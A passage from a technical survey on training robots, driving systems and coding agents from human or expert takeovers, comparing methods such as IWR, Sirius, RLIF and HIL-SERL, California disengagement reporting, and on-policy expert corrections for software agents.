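HG-DAgger applies the behaviour-cloning loss to the demonstrations and to steps 7 to 10, and discards steps 1 to 6. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) that this can make each new policy too different from the last. If the approach in steps 1 to 4 is missing from the data, the next learner may carry the pod along another path, never reach the position the operator corrected, and make new mistakes elsewhere.

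Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps every step but draws half of each training batch from takeovers and half from everything else. The loss is

‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

where s_I and a_I are a state and the operator's action from a takeover, and s_R and a_R come from the rest of the data. People tend to step in where a task needs precision, such as at the slot of the coffee machine, so the extra weight goes to the hardest parts of the task.

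Suppose the coffee run belongs to a pool of 1,000 steps: 300 from demonstrations, 100 from takeovers, 50 from the learner just before a takeover and 550 from the learner at other times. The 100 takeover steps fill half of each batch, so each counts five times as much as it would under uniform sampling, and each of the other 900 counts 0.56 times as much.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated arm. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations, then supervised three rounds. Each round ended when the takeovers had added about a third as many steps as the initial demonstrations contained. For comparison, operators also recorded extra full demonstrations with the same number of human-controlled steps.

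| Task | Starting policy | Extra demonstrations | HG-DAgger | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threading a rod through a ring (one operator) | 58.0% | 76.7% | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Loading a coffee machine (three operators) | 52.0% | 64.9% | 69.6% | 87.5% |

These are the best success rates among the saved versions of each policy, so they overstate every method's performance. IWR still reached 87.3% and 85.6% when trained on the data gathered with HG-DAgger's policies, so its advantage came mostly from how it used the data. Balancing the batches also mattered. Keeping the learner's steps without balancing gave 74.7% on threading, no better than discarding those steps.

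### Treating the seconds before a takeover as suspect

IWR also trains the robot to repeat the drift in steps 5 and 6, which may be one reason why imitating the learner's own steps backfired for the BlenDAgger team. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, drop the suspect steps. Their system, Sirius, sorts the data into four classes and gives each step the weight

w = P\*(c) / P(c)

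P(c) is the share of class c in the data, and P\*(c) is the share it should have in training. Takeovers get half of the training share, demonstrations keep their natural share, steps just before a takeover get nothing, and the learner's other steps get the rest. In the pool above, those other steps make up 55% of the data but get 20% of the training share, so their weight is 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36. Liu and colleagues cut the 15 steps before each takeover because their operator took about two seconds to react. In the coffee run, the suspect steps are 5 and 6.

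After three rounds, Sirius outperformed IWR by 8% on two simulated tasks and 27% on two real ones, where each method had one training run and 32 test trials. Success peaked when takeovers made up half of the training weight. Liu and colleagues also capped the stored data at 500 runs and deleted the runs with the fewest takeovers first. Training on the capped data matched or beat training on all the data, which exceeded 3,000 runs on one task, and it converged twice as fast.

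Giving steps 5 and 6 no weight keeps the learner from copying the drift, but it doesn't teach the learner to avoid it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, fit a cost function Q(s, a) to the whole log, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. The log supplies three constraints, and training penalizes any violation:

- In steps 1 to 4, nobody interfered, so the learner's actions should cost at most a threshold B. The penalty is max(0, Q(s, a) − B).
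- Steps 5 and 6 led to a takeover, so they should cost more than B. The penalty is max(0, B − Q(s, a)).
- In steps 7 to 10, the operator's action a should cost less than any alternative a′. The penalty is the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over the alternatives.

The last penalty is multiplied by a factor λ, which sets how much the operator's actions count relative to when they took over. If the operator doesn't take over, that counts as mild approval. The learner's action at step 3 only has to be good enough, whereas IWR trains the policy to reproduce that action.

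Spencer and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn. With behaviour cloning, the car still hit obstacles after 24 demonstrations. With HG-DAgger it stopped colliding after 223 steps of human control, and with Expert Intervention Learning it did so after 311. But the HG-DAgger car weaved, because its data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. Its final steering was 90% jerkier than the human driver's, while steering learned with Expert Intervention Learning was 18% jerkier. Spencer and colleagues also give an example of a learner that copies the recoveries perfectly and still keeps needing them. The car chose among 64 fixed manoeuvres using a few hand-built features, so the experiment doesn't show how well Expert Intervention Learning would work with a large network.

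### Labelling actions as desirable or undesirable

Language-model developers often train on preferences, using pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. A robot seldom gets such pairs, because once it has acted, nobody can try a different action from the same state. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a variant of preference training that needs only one label per action. It labels the ten steps before a takeover as undesirable, and demonstrations, corrections and the learner's other steps as desirable.

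Let r be the logarithm of how much more probable the model now makes an action than it did at the start of the round. Training maximizes

- λ_D σ(r − z₀) for a desirable action
- λ_U σ(z₀ − r) for an undesirable one

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and z₀ measures how far the whole model has moved since the start of the round. Training therefore makes the operator's action at step 8 more probable and the learner's drift at step 6 less probable.

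The λ weights address a problem specific to robots. The model, OpenVLA, outputs movements as discrete tokens, and a token's probability doesn't show whether a wrong movement was off by a millimetre or a hand's width. Xia and colleagues use the distance between the predicted and recorded movements instead. A desirable action counts more when the model's prediction is far from it, and an undesirable one counts more when the prediction is still close to it. They also fix each batch at 50% expert actions, 25% corrections and 25% failures. On four simulated tasks, with 50 supervised runs each, the method improved more reliably than imitation and other preference methods.

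Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, construct the missing pairs. When a person overrides the learner, a model predicts where the learner's action would have led over the next L steps. The learner is then trained as if the person's action were also better than its own in each predicted state. A larger L covers more of the dangerous states, but a correction meant for step 7 may be wrong at step 10. Their bound on the learner's shortfall has one term for dangerous states left uncovered and another for corrections applied where they are wrong.

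### Turning the takeover into a reward

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLIF* that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. They therefore give the learner's last step before each takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, then train by reinforcement learning, which looks for actions that lead to the highest total reward. In the coffee run, step 6 gets −1. The algorithm also learns from the other nine steps, but the learner gets no reward for copying the operator.

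The penalty spreads backward through the estimated values. If future rewards lose 10% of their value per step and every run went the same way, step 5 would be worth −0.9 and step 1 about −0.59. Runs in which the learner behaves differently and nobody steps in raise the values of the shared early steps, so the low values end up concentrated on the steps where the learner drifts. Because a reward of 0 means only that nobody intervened, a robot that dawdles scores as well as one that works, unless the supervisor also interrupts dawdling.

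Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reward the result instead. In HIL-SERL, an image classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, so the takeover itself has no penalty. The system keeps demonstrations and takeovers in one store and everything from the training runs, including takeovers, in another, and draws half of each batch from each. In the 1,000-step pool, a takeover step would come up nearly three times as often as a learner step.

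This table shows how each method would treat the ten-step run. A weight of 1 means a step counts as much as it would under even sampling.

| Method | Steps 1–4 (learner) | Steps 5–6 (learner drifts) | Steps 7–10 (operator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Unused | Unused | Imitated, weight 2.5 |
| IWR | Imitated, weight 0.56 | Imitated, weight 0.56 | Imitated, weight 5 |
| Sirius | Imitated, weight 0.36 | Weight 0 | Imitated, weight 5 |
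| Expert Intervention Learning | Cost at most B | Cost above B | Operator's action costs least |
| Action Preference Optimization | Desirable | Undesirable | Desirable |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward 0, then −1 | Reward 0 |
| HIL-SERL | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Reward 0, then 1 at step 10 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test runs on each of 12 real tasks, such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On the ten tasks where people could step in, HG-DAgger averaged 54% success with the same number of episodes and a similar amount of intervention. The corrections were essential for the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the same learning algorithm as HIL-SERL reached 48% on inserting the memory card and 0% on fitting a car dashboard.

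HIL-SERL requires a lot of human control during training. When Lin and colleagues ran it on five tasks of their own, a person controlled 54% of the training steps. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the estimated values and make training unstable. The inflation probably occurs because the reward for a rescued run also raises the estimates for the states before the takeover, as if the learner could have finished alone. Luo and colleagues recommend making specific corrections and then letting the robot explore on its own again.

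Reinforcement learning also needs fresh experience. Liu and colleagues tried an offline version on the fixed Sirius logs, with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for takeover steps and −0.25 for the steps just before a takeover, and it did worse than weighted imitation. Every run in those logs ended in success because the operator always rescued it, so the algorithm had little information for telling good states from bad ones.

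### When the person is late, clumsy or inconsistent

The performance of methods that imitate corrections depends on the corrector's skill. Luo and colleagues measured this on a simulated walking figure, using experts they had deliberately made worse. A score of 100 matches a near-optimal policy. The HG-DAgger results use random takeovers at 85% of steps, the setting that gave it its best scores on this task.

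| Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, takeovers when the learner errs | RLIF, takeovers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 112.7 | 109.0 | 106.5 |
| About 70 | 69.7 | 99.7 | 75.6 |
| About 20 | 19.7 | 102.9 | 19.1 |

HG-DAgger performed almost exactly as well as its expert. RLIF learned to walk well from an expert that could barely walk, but only when the takeovers came at the right moments. In the third column, a separate, much better judge decided when to step in, and results got worse as Luo and colleagues degraded that judge. RLIF therefore suits a supervisor who recognizes mistakes but handles the controls badly. With people supervising a real arm, RLIF succeeded 100% of the time at fitting a peg with 1.5 mm of clearance and 95% of the time at unfolding a cloth.

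HIL-SERL depends even less on the operator's skill, because it rewards the policy for completing the task. Its policies took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for the imitation baselines. But it needs a reliable success detector, which is harder to build for folding laundry than for seating a memory card.

Late takeovers cause different problems. Sirius, Expert Intervention Learning and Action Preference Optimization all assume that the mistake lies within a fixed number of steps before the takeover. If the coffee pod had started to drift at step 3, a two-step window would treat steps 3 and 4 as correct, while a six-step window would label the good approach as bad along with the drift. The window therefore has to match how long the operator waits, and two seconds is too short for a supervisor who holds back on purpose. RLIF needs no window because its penalty spreads back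 to earlier steps by itself, although it weakens with distance.

None of the methods that rely on timing copes well with a supervisor who steps in unpredictably. Spencer and colleagues tested a driving game in which the simulated expert scored similar-looking states very differently. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, then levelled off below the performance a consistent expert would allow. In another simulation, they varied how strict the supervisor was, and a moderately strict supervisor gave the best results. A strict supervisor used up human effort without letting the learner make informative mistakes, and a lax one gave too little feedback. Sirius had only one operator per task, so its results don't show what happens when several people with different habits contribute to one log.

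A team can avoid some of these problems by using corrections only to get started. In the later stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robot foundation model π₀ trains only on the robots' own successful runs. For each failed run, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end, leaving out the last third of a second because the person marking the failure may have reacted late. It finds the ten most similar stretches in the successful runs and trains more often on the actions in them. This stage raised success at packing a phone from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots, and the final policies for all five tasks succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials.

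## Retraining driving systems on disengagements and takeovers

Drivers take over from supervised cars every day, without dedicated data-collection sessions. The cars' logs can contain all the data that the robotics methods use. But a car in traffic can't pause or rewind, and drivers often take over when the policy has made no mistake. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a driver who reacts one second late starts the correction 15 metres too far down the road.

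A *disengagement* is the end of automated driving, whether the driver or the system triggers it. A takeover also includes the human driving that follows. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet in which the car saves 30 seconds of driving before each takeover and 30 seconds after it. The log contains camera and laser-scanner data, information about the scene, the paths the driving model planned and the driver's correction. An engineer can therefore check what the model observed, what it was about to do and what the driver did instead. Public disengagement reports contain almost none of this information.

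### What California's reports recorded

From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report disengagements every year. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, companies reported the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what ended automated driving, and a plain-language account of the circumstances. They also reported each vehicle's monthly mileage.

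A typical entry might state that a test driver took control on a city street in rain because the car was slow to yield to a cyclist. To retrain a policy on that event, an engineer would need the cyclist's position, the car's planned path, and the driver's steering and braking, all recorded several times a second. The reports didn't have to include any of these, so they can't serve as training data.

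The reports are also a poor basis for comparing safety. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with 20 takeovers, of which five were clearly necessary. If one reports only those five and the other reports all 20, the first appears to drive 20,000 miles per disengagement and the second 5,000, although their cars did equally well. Such differences in counting are plausible because the rule left the driver and the company to judge what safe operation required. Even the regulator, the California Department of Motor Vehicles, describes the old rule more broadly than the regulation's own definition, saying in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that the rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

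The reports also left out much of the driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), they excluded simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer its service to the public. The nine million miles in the title cover the year to November 2025. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. A company could also improve its rate by testing on easier roads, and a falling takeover rate within a single fleet can mislead for similar reasons.

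California dropped disengagement reports when new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. The DMV said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and the industry had opposed expanding them. An earlier draft, described in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), would have required applicants for a driverless testing permit to explain the causes of each disengagement and how they had fixed them. Those explanations would have been much closer to what a retraining team needs, but the final rules left out the requirement. The table shows the current requirements from California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

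| Permit | System failures | Immobilized vehicles | Hard braking | Mileage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Monthly | – | Monthly | Monthly |
| Driverless testing | – | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
| Deployment | Quarterly, where a person must be ready to take over | Quarterly, where no person has to be ready | – | Quarterly |

Companies must also report collisions under every permit. A *system failure* is a malfunction that keeps the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher.

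The new data may be a better measure of safety, but they contain less information about the policy's mistakes. If the software works as designed but plans a bad lane change, a driver's takeover probably doesn't count as a response to a malfunction. In Ren and colleagues' fleet logs, 35.8% of takeovers involved navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% avoiding obstacles. Many of these takeovers would probably never appear in a public report.

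### What companies have documented

The clearest evidence on retraining from real takeovers comes from papers with company co-authors. *Improving While Deployed* has a co-author affiliated with the carmaker Changan, and its model runs on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Staff of the ride-hailing company Didi co-wrote *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. Staff of the vehicle maker Dongfeng co-wrote *DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which uses disengagements of autonomous buses on fixed routes.

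The three papers describe how the teams turned takeovers into training data and how much the retrained policies improved in simulation. Ren and colleagues write that companies could send such updates to production cars over the air. Yang and colleagues describe an automatic loop that retrains the policy and returns it to the buses, which they say gradually reduces disengagements. None of the three papers reports how often people took over on the road before and after an update. Ren and colleagues cite on-road improvements from another project, *World Engine* (2026), but that project uses fleet logs to generate dangerous traffic situations instead of learning from drivers' corrections.

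### Finding the takeovers that show a mistake

A driver may take over because they want to stop at a shop, because a manoeuvre felt uncomfortable, or because the system shut itself down. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system switching off. The State Assembly's account attributes the shutdown to tiny rounding differences that a diagnostic function could wrongly flag as an error in the car's location. Retraining the driving policy on that event would not have fixed the fault, which was in other code.

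Yang and colleagues count an event as a disengagement only if 30 consecutive frames of automated driving are followed by 20 consecutive frames of manual driving, which excludes brief touches of the controls. They then replay each event in simulation with the pretrained policy driving, and keep it only if the policy consistently fails. This left 756 cases for training. No one has to guess why the driver took over, but the test depends on the simulator reproducing the original difficulty.

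Zhou and colleagues look for the cause of a takeover in the behaviour of other road users. They train a model on the driving agent's past experience to predict where each nearby person or vehicle will be one second later. For each object, the system samples 1,000 predictions and estimates how probable the object's actual position was. If the probability is below 0.01%, the agent has probably met something unfamiliar. The system searches back from the takeover for the object's first such moment and treats it as the start of the cause. If a cyclist who should have yielded speeds up instead, the cause starts when the cyclist accelerates. If nothing unusual happened, the system classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

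In a test on 2,400 frames of ordinary driving, the system correctly found no cause in 92.5%. Counting only objects within 20 metres raised this to 99.7%. These frames stood in for casual takeovers, so the test doesn't show how well the system recognizes a real driver's unnecessary intervention. The method also discards cases where the car misses its turn while everyone around it drives normally, because it finds no cause. Navigation was the largest category in Ren and colleagues' logs, so a fleet that relied on this filter alone could lose many of its most useful cases.

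Where a reconstructed scene starts also matters for training. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 100 cases of each of two event types in the driving simulator CARLA and trained a policy on at most five cases per type by reinforcement learning. In some episodes the cyclist repeats the recorded dash, and in others a traffic model controls the cyclist, so the policy can't memorize one path. Training barely improved the policy when scenes began at the takeover, because the policy had to act earlier, but starting as early as possible was not best either.

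The policies that started from the detected cause passed 82% of the cases with a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road and 81% of those with a car cutting in, compared with 55% and 58% for replaying the raw logs. A pass means that the car neither crashes nor gets stuck. In the crossing cases, the new policy never collided, so it must have got stuck in the remaining 18%, while the policy that started from a randomly chosen moment got stuck in 39%. Zhou and colleagues trained their initial policy in the simulator, so the policy they retrained was not the one that had caused the robotaxi takeovers.

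### Why late corrections teach late reactions

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a stationary obstacle blocks the lane 45 metres ahead. To stop in time, it needs a constant deceleration equal to its speed squared divided by twice the distance to the obstacle.

| Braking starts | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 45 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| After 1 second | 30 m | 3.75 m/s² |
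| After 2 seconds | 15 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| After 2.5 seconds | 7.5 m | 15 m/s² |

Braking immediately is comfortable. Braking after two seconds requires an emergency stop, and after 2.5 seconds the tyres can't provide enough grip to stop in time. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself easily uses up those two seconds.

Many driving models are trained to predict a path instead of a single action, so they learn the delay before a correction along with the correction. The model of Ren and colleagues plans the next six seconds, ten times a second. In ordinary imitation, the target for each frame is the path the car took over those six seconds. For a frame three seconds before a takeover, that path is three seconds of the policy's faulty driving followed by three seconds of the driver's correction. A model that copies it learns to keep driving towards the obstacle for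 45 metres and then brake hard.

Dropping the frames just before a takeover, as Sirius does with robots, would remove the moments when an earlier reaction would have helped. RLIF would penalize those frames without supplying a better path.

### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues construct that better path from the driver's own correction. After removing recordings with missing sensor data or broken trajectories, they had 11,162 takeover segments with about four million usable frames. For a frame at time t, let p(s) be the car's recorded position s seconds later. A shifted candidate is the path

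p(0.1k + Δ) − p(Δ), for k = 1 to 60

The shift Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. The formula takes the part of the recording that starts Δ seconds later and moves it back to the car's current position. If the driver steers left two seconds from now and Δ is 1.5, the candidate path steers left after half a second. At 15 m/s, the car covers 7.5 metres before steering instead of 30. The log continues after the takeover, so real driving also fills the end of the six-second path.

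A shifted path can start at a speed or heading that doesn't match the car's. Ren and colleagues discard the path if its initial speed is off by more than 5 m/s or its heading by more than 30 degrees, and use a randomly altered version of the recorded path instead. Moving a manoeuvre earlier also changes where it happens. A swerve around a pedestrian may work just as well 20 metres sooner, but a right turn made that early may run over the kerb. In two of the four cases Ren and colleagues illustrate, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp, the shifted path left the road.

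For this reason, the candidates also include the deployed model's own 32 planned paths and three random variations of each, made by stretching or shrinking the path lengthwise and sideways. With the recorded path and its five shifted versions, this makes 134 candidates per frame. The model's own plans also help when the takeover was unnecessary.

A separate network, the *scorer*, then rates the candidates for the scene. It learns from two signals. The first rewards it for ranking highest the candidate closest to the path the car actually took. This signal has full weight in normal driving and after a takeover, but only a tenth of that weight in the six seconds before one. The second applies only to those six seconds and penalizes a high score for the recorded path:

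log(1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt))

Here s_rec is the score of the recorded path and s_alt is a kind of average score of the alternatives. The penalty is 2.13 if the recorded path scores two points above the alternatives, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.13 if it scores two points below. Like Action Preference Optimization, the penalty requires knowing only that the recorded path led to a takeover, not which alternative would have been right.

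The last step replaces a training target only if the frame falls in the six seconds before a takeover and the best candidate scores more than 0.1 above the recorded path. In a sample of training batches, this changed 34% of the targets in that window. Ren and colleagues then retrained only the parts of the model that propose and choose paths. The scorer doesn't run in the car, so the retrained model needs no extra onboard computing power.

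### Results in reconstructed scenes

Testing a new driving policy on old logs requires a scene that changes with the car's position. Ren and colleagues reconstructed 596 scenes from takeovers they had kept out of training, using 4D Gaussian splatting, which builds a moving three-dimensional scene from sensor recordings. When the retrained model steers differently, the simulator renders new camera images and laser scans from the new position. This makes the evaluation *closed-loop*, meaning the policy's actions change what it sees next. A run succeeded if it passed automatic checks, mainly for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. The table covers the 587 scenes that ran without technical faults for every method, and the scene counts per category are calculated from the published percentages.

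| Situation | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
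| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation helped overall, but it succeeded in five fewer scenes with a car cutting in and one fewer with an obstacle than the deployed model did. These losses may be chance, though they fit the concern that unnecessary or late takeovers can damage a skill the model already had. The full method succeeded in 63 more scenes than the deployed model and 37 more than direct imitation. In one scene with a pedestrian, the deployed model braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit the person. The retrained model braked earlier, at up to 3.8 m/s², and nearly stopped.

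The choice of candidates made a large difference. Overall success was 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, hardly better than direct imitation, and rose to 81.48% only when the shifts reached 2.5 seconds. Leaving out the random variations of the model's plans reduced it to 73.23%, while using five variations per plan instead of three gave 78.62%. These runs used a slightly different set of valid scenes. The uneven results suggest that the method is sensitive to its settings. Ren and colleagues ran these comparisons on the same benchmark as the main test, so if they also chose the settings there, 81.60% is somewhat optimistic.

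Restricting the replacements also helped. When the system could replace any target from automated driving whenever a candidate scored higher, it changed 78% of the targets it had counted before, and success fell by about two points. Another variant, which trained the driving model directly to maximize the scorer's rating, reached 77.34%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model's plans drifted away from the kind the scorer had learned to rate.

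The deployed model passed 71% of scenes in which a person had taken over. Some of those takeovers were probably unnecessary, but the checks also miss some good reasons for taking over. The listed checks don't include whether the car followed its route, so a missed turn could count as a pass, even though navigation caused the largest share of takeovers. A car that brakes too readily could also score well. All the scenes came from takeovers, so the results don't show whether the retrained model still drives as well on uneventful trips.

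The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the retrained car. If it brakes earlier than the original car did, a vehicle behind it may run into it where a real driver would have slowed down. If it drives through a gap that another driver would have closed, the simulation may count a success that would not happen on the road. The recorded traffic had also reacted to the original car and to the driver's takeover. Retraining is supposed to make the policy depart from the log, but the replay becomes less realistic the further it does.

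### Learning from altered scenes

Yang and colleagues keep the drivers' corrections but change the scenes around them. They start from a planner pretrained on about a million samples of city driving and create safe and unsafe versions of each of their 756 bus cases. For a safe version, they move the bus slightly or remove vehicles that don't affect it, then check that the scene is still collision-free. For an unsafe version, they may insert a slow vehicle in front of the bus, delete the vehicle it was following, or push the bus towards a collision.

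Training then teaches the planner to imitate the driver in the original and safe versions, while limiting how much the planner changes. It also uses *contrastive learning*, which makes the planner's internal features similar for the original and safe versions but different for the unsafe ones. The unsafe versions have no imitation target, because the driver's recorded path makes no sense once the traffic has changed.

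On more than 2,500 scenes from past bus disengagements, the pretrained planner had a combined score of 44.56 for safety, comfort and progress. Direct retraining on the cases raised it to 51.53, and adding only the safe versions gave 51.23. The full method reached 69.66, which is 56% above the pretrained planner and 35% above direct retraining. Neither figure matches the 48.6% gain that Yang and colleagues report in their summary. The collision measure improved only from 94.61 to 96.48, where 100 is best, while progress along the route rose from 41.08 to 75.42. Most of the gain therefore came from better progress and more time before a possible collision. Buses repeat the same routes, so the results don't show how the planner would perform on a new route.

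### When the expert is a program

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of drivers taking over late by simulating the driver. The simulated driver is a rule-based planner with access to the exact position of everything in CARLA. It runs alongside the learner and takes control for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the learner's by more than 0.2. Each round added about 5,800 to 8,600 samples.

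Each round has two stages. The learner first imitates the expert on all demonstrations and takeovers so far, as in DAgger. It then does preference training on pairs from the newest takeovers, in which the expert's action is marked as better than the learner's own most probable action. Imitation raises the probability of the right action but does little to lower the probability of a wrong action that the learner still ranks higher. On 220 test routes, imitation alone raised the success rate from 25.35% to 29.82%, preference training alone raised it to 33.18%, and both together raised it to 34.88%.

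After four rounds, success reached 40.83%, and the driving score, which combines distance completed with a penalty for violations, rose from 61.82 to 71.39. A fifth round brought no clear gain. The expert succeeded on 83.49% of the routes, but it has information the learner lacks. For example, the learner detects traffic lights without recognizing their colour, so it can't learn when to stop from more corrections at red lights. Its open-loop error, the average distance between its planned paths and the recorded ones, grew slightly from 0.87 to 0.91 metres. The learner drove much better despite this, so a team that checked only open-loop error would have rejected the improved policy.

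Ren and colleagues also place *TakeVLA* (2026) among the studies that use simulated takeovers. *TakeVLA* adds written guidance about the moments before a takeover and then uses reinforcement learning in imagined scenarios.

The table compares the four studies that report results. The scores use different tests, so only the gains within a row are comparable.

| Study | Source of takeovers | Before retraining | Simpler retraining | Full method |
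|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Real, production cars | 70.87% success | 75.30%, direct imitation | 81.60% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real robotaxi events, rebuilt in CARLA | – | 55% and 58% passed, raw replay | 82% and 81% |
| Yang and colleagues | Real, buses | Score of 44.56 | 51.53, direct imitation | 69.66 |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated expert | 25.35% success | 29.82%, imitation only | 40.83% after four rounds |

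In both studies that imitated real drivers' corrections directly, imitation produced the smaller part of the total gain. The simulated expert's corrections were prompt and consistent, but much of the gain still came from preference training and further rounds. Drivers' late reactions therefore explain only part of why copying corrections falls short.

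## Training software agents with mid-task corrections from a stronger model

Unlike a car in traffic, a coding session can be paused after any command and handed to a stronger model with its files unchanged. This removes the reaction delay that spoils many drivers' corrections. The difficulties come instead from the state, which is a text that grows with every turn.

### A state made of text

Suppose a student model has spent 20 turns looking for a bug, and its session record has grown to perhaps 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A teacher model that takes over must read it all before issuing its first command, so later corrections take more compute. The record also presents the student's wrong theories as if the teacher had written them. But the teacher has exactly the same information as the student, unlike the planners in Mario and CARLA.

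To measure the gap between student and teacher sessions, Lauffer and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two students trained to imitate its runs, one with 7 billion parameters (7B) and one with 32 billion (32B). Each model produced 50 rollouts on ten bug-fixing tasks. At every turn, an embedding model converted the session so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, placing similar texts close together. The researchers then measured the distance between each student's cluster of points and the teacher's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30 and rose steadily after that. Different samples of the teacher's own runs stayed close to each other throughout, so normal variation between runs alone does not explain the growth.

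In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer adds that the 7B and 32B students drifted by very similar amounts. The measure of drift can't distinguish a mistake from a different but sensible approach. Either way, the student ends up in sessions that the teacher's runs don't cover.

### Letting the teacher finish

The remedy Lauffer and colleagues propose is *on-policy expert corrections*, in which the student starts a session and the teacher finishes it:

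1. Draw a switching turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. Run the student until that turn. If it submits a patch earlier, discard the session.
3. Rewrite the record in the teacher's format for prompts and commands, then let the teacher finish. Nobody tells the teacher that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. Run the task's unit tests and keep only the sessions that pass.
5. Discard any session with the same action three times in a row, or with 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
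6. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's turns. The student's own turns stay in the input, but a *mask* excludes them from the loss.

AggreVaTe also has the expert finish the run, but it learns from the run's total cost, while this recipe copies the teacher's actions.

In the main experiment, the teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the student was a 32B model already trained on 2,000 of the teacher's runs. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real bug reports from Python projects. In one pass over 2,308 training tasks, 62.3% of the corrected sessions passed their tests.

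| Further training of the 32B student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 cloned runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 cloned runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 cloned runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs without the mask | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

The best mixture solved 20 more of the 500 tasks than cloning alone, with almost the same number of training runs. This is encouraging but not decisive, because each score has a sampling error of about two points and the test set-up can change a score by about as much as the mixture did. When Lauffer and colleagues retested a published 32B model, it scored 36.4% instead of the reported 40.2%.

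The mask and the filter account for much of the result. Without the mask, the student also learned to repeat the fruitless searching that came before the switch, and nearly all of the gain disappeared, though the mask made no difference for the 7B student. The repetition filter removed only 45 sessions in the 32B experiment, less than 4% of the total, and all of them had passed their tests. An agent can solve an easy task despite a long loop, and the dozens of nearly identical actions in that loop then have a large influence on training. Training the 32B student only on its own successful sessions made it much worse, which matches what BlenDAgger and Mulligan reported when robots imitated themselves.

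Lauffer and colleagues also report that later switches help more. They trained students on equal numbers of corrected sessions with switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 or 16–30, and the students solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the tasks, respectively. The best and worst results differ by only eight tasks, so they are weak evidence about the best moment to switch.

### Mixing control turn by turn

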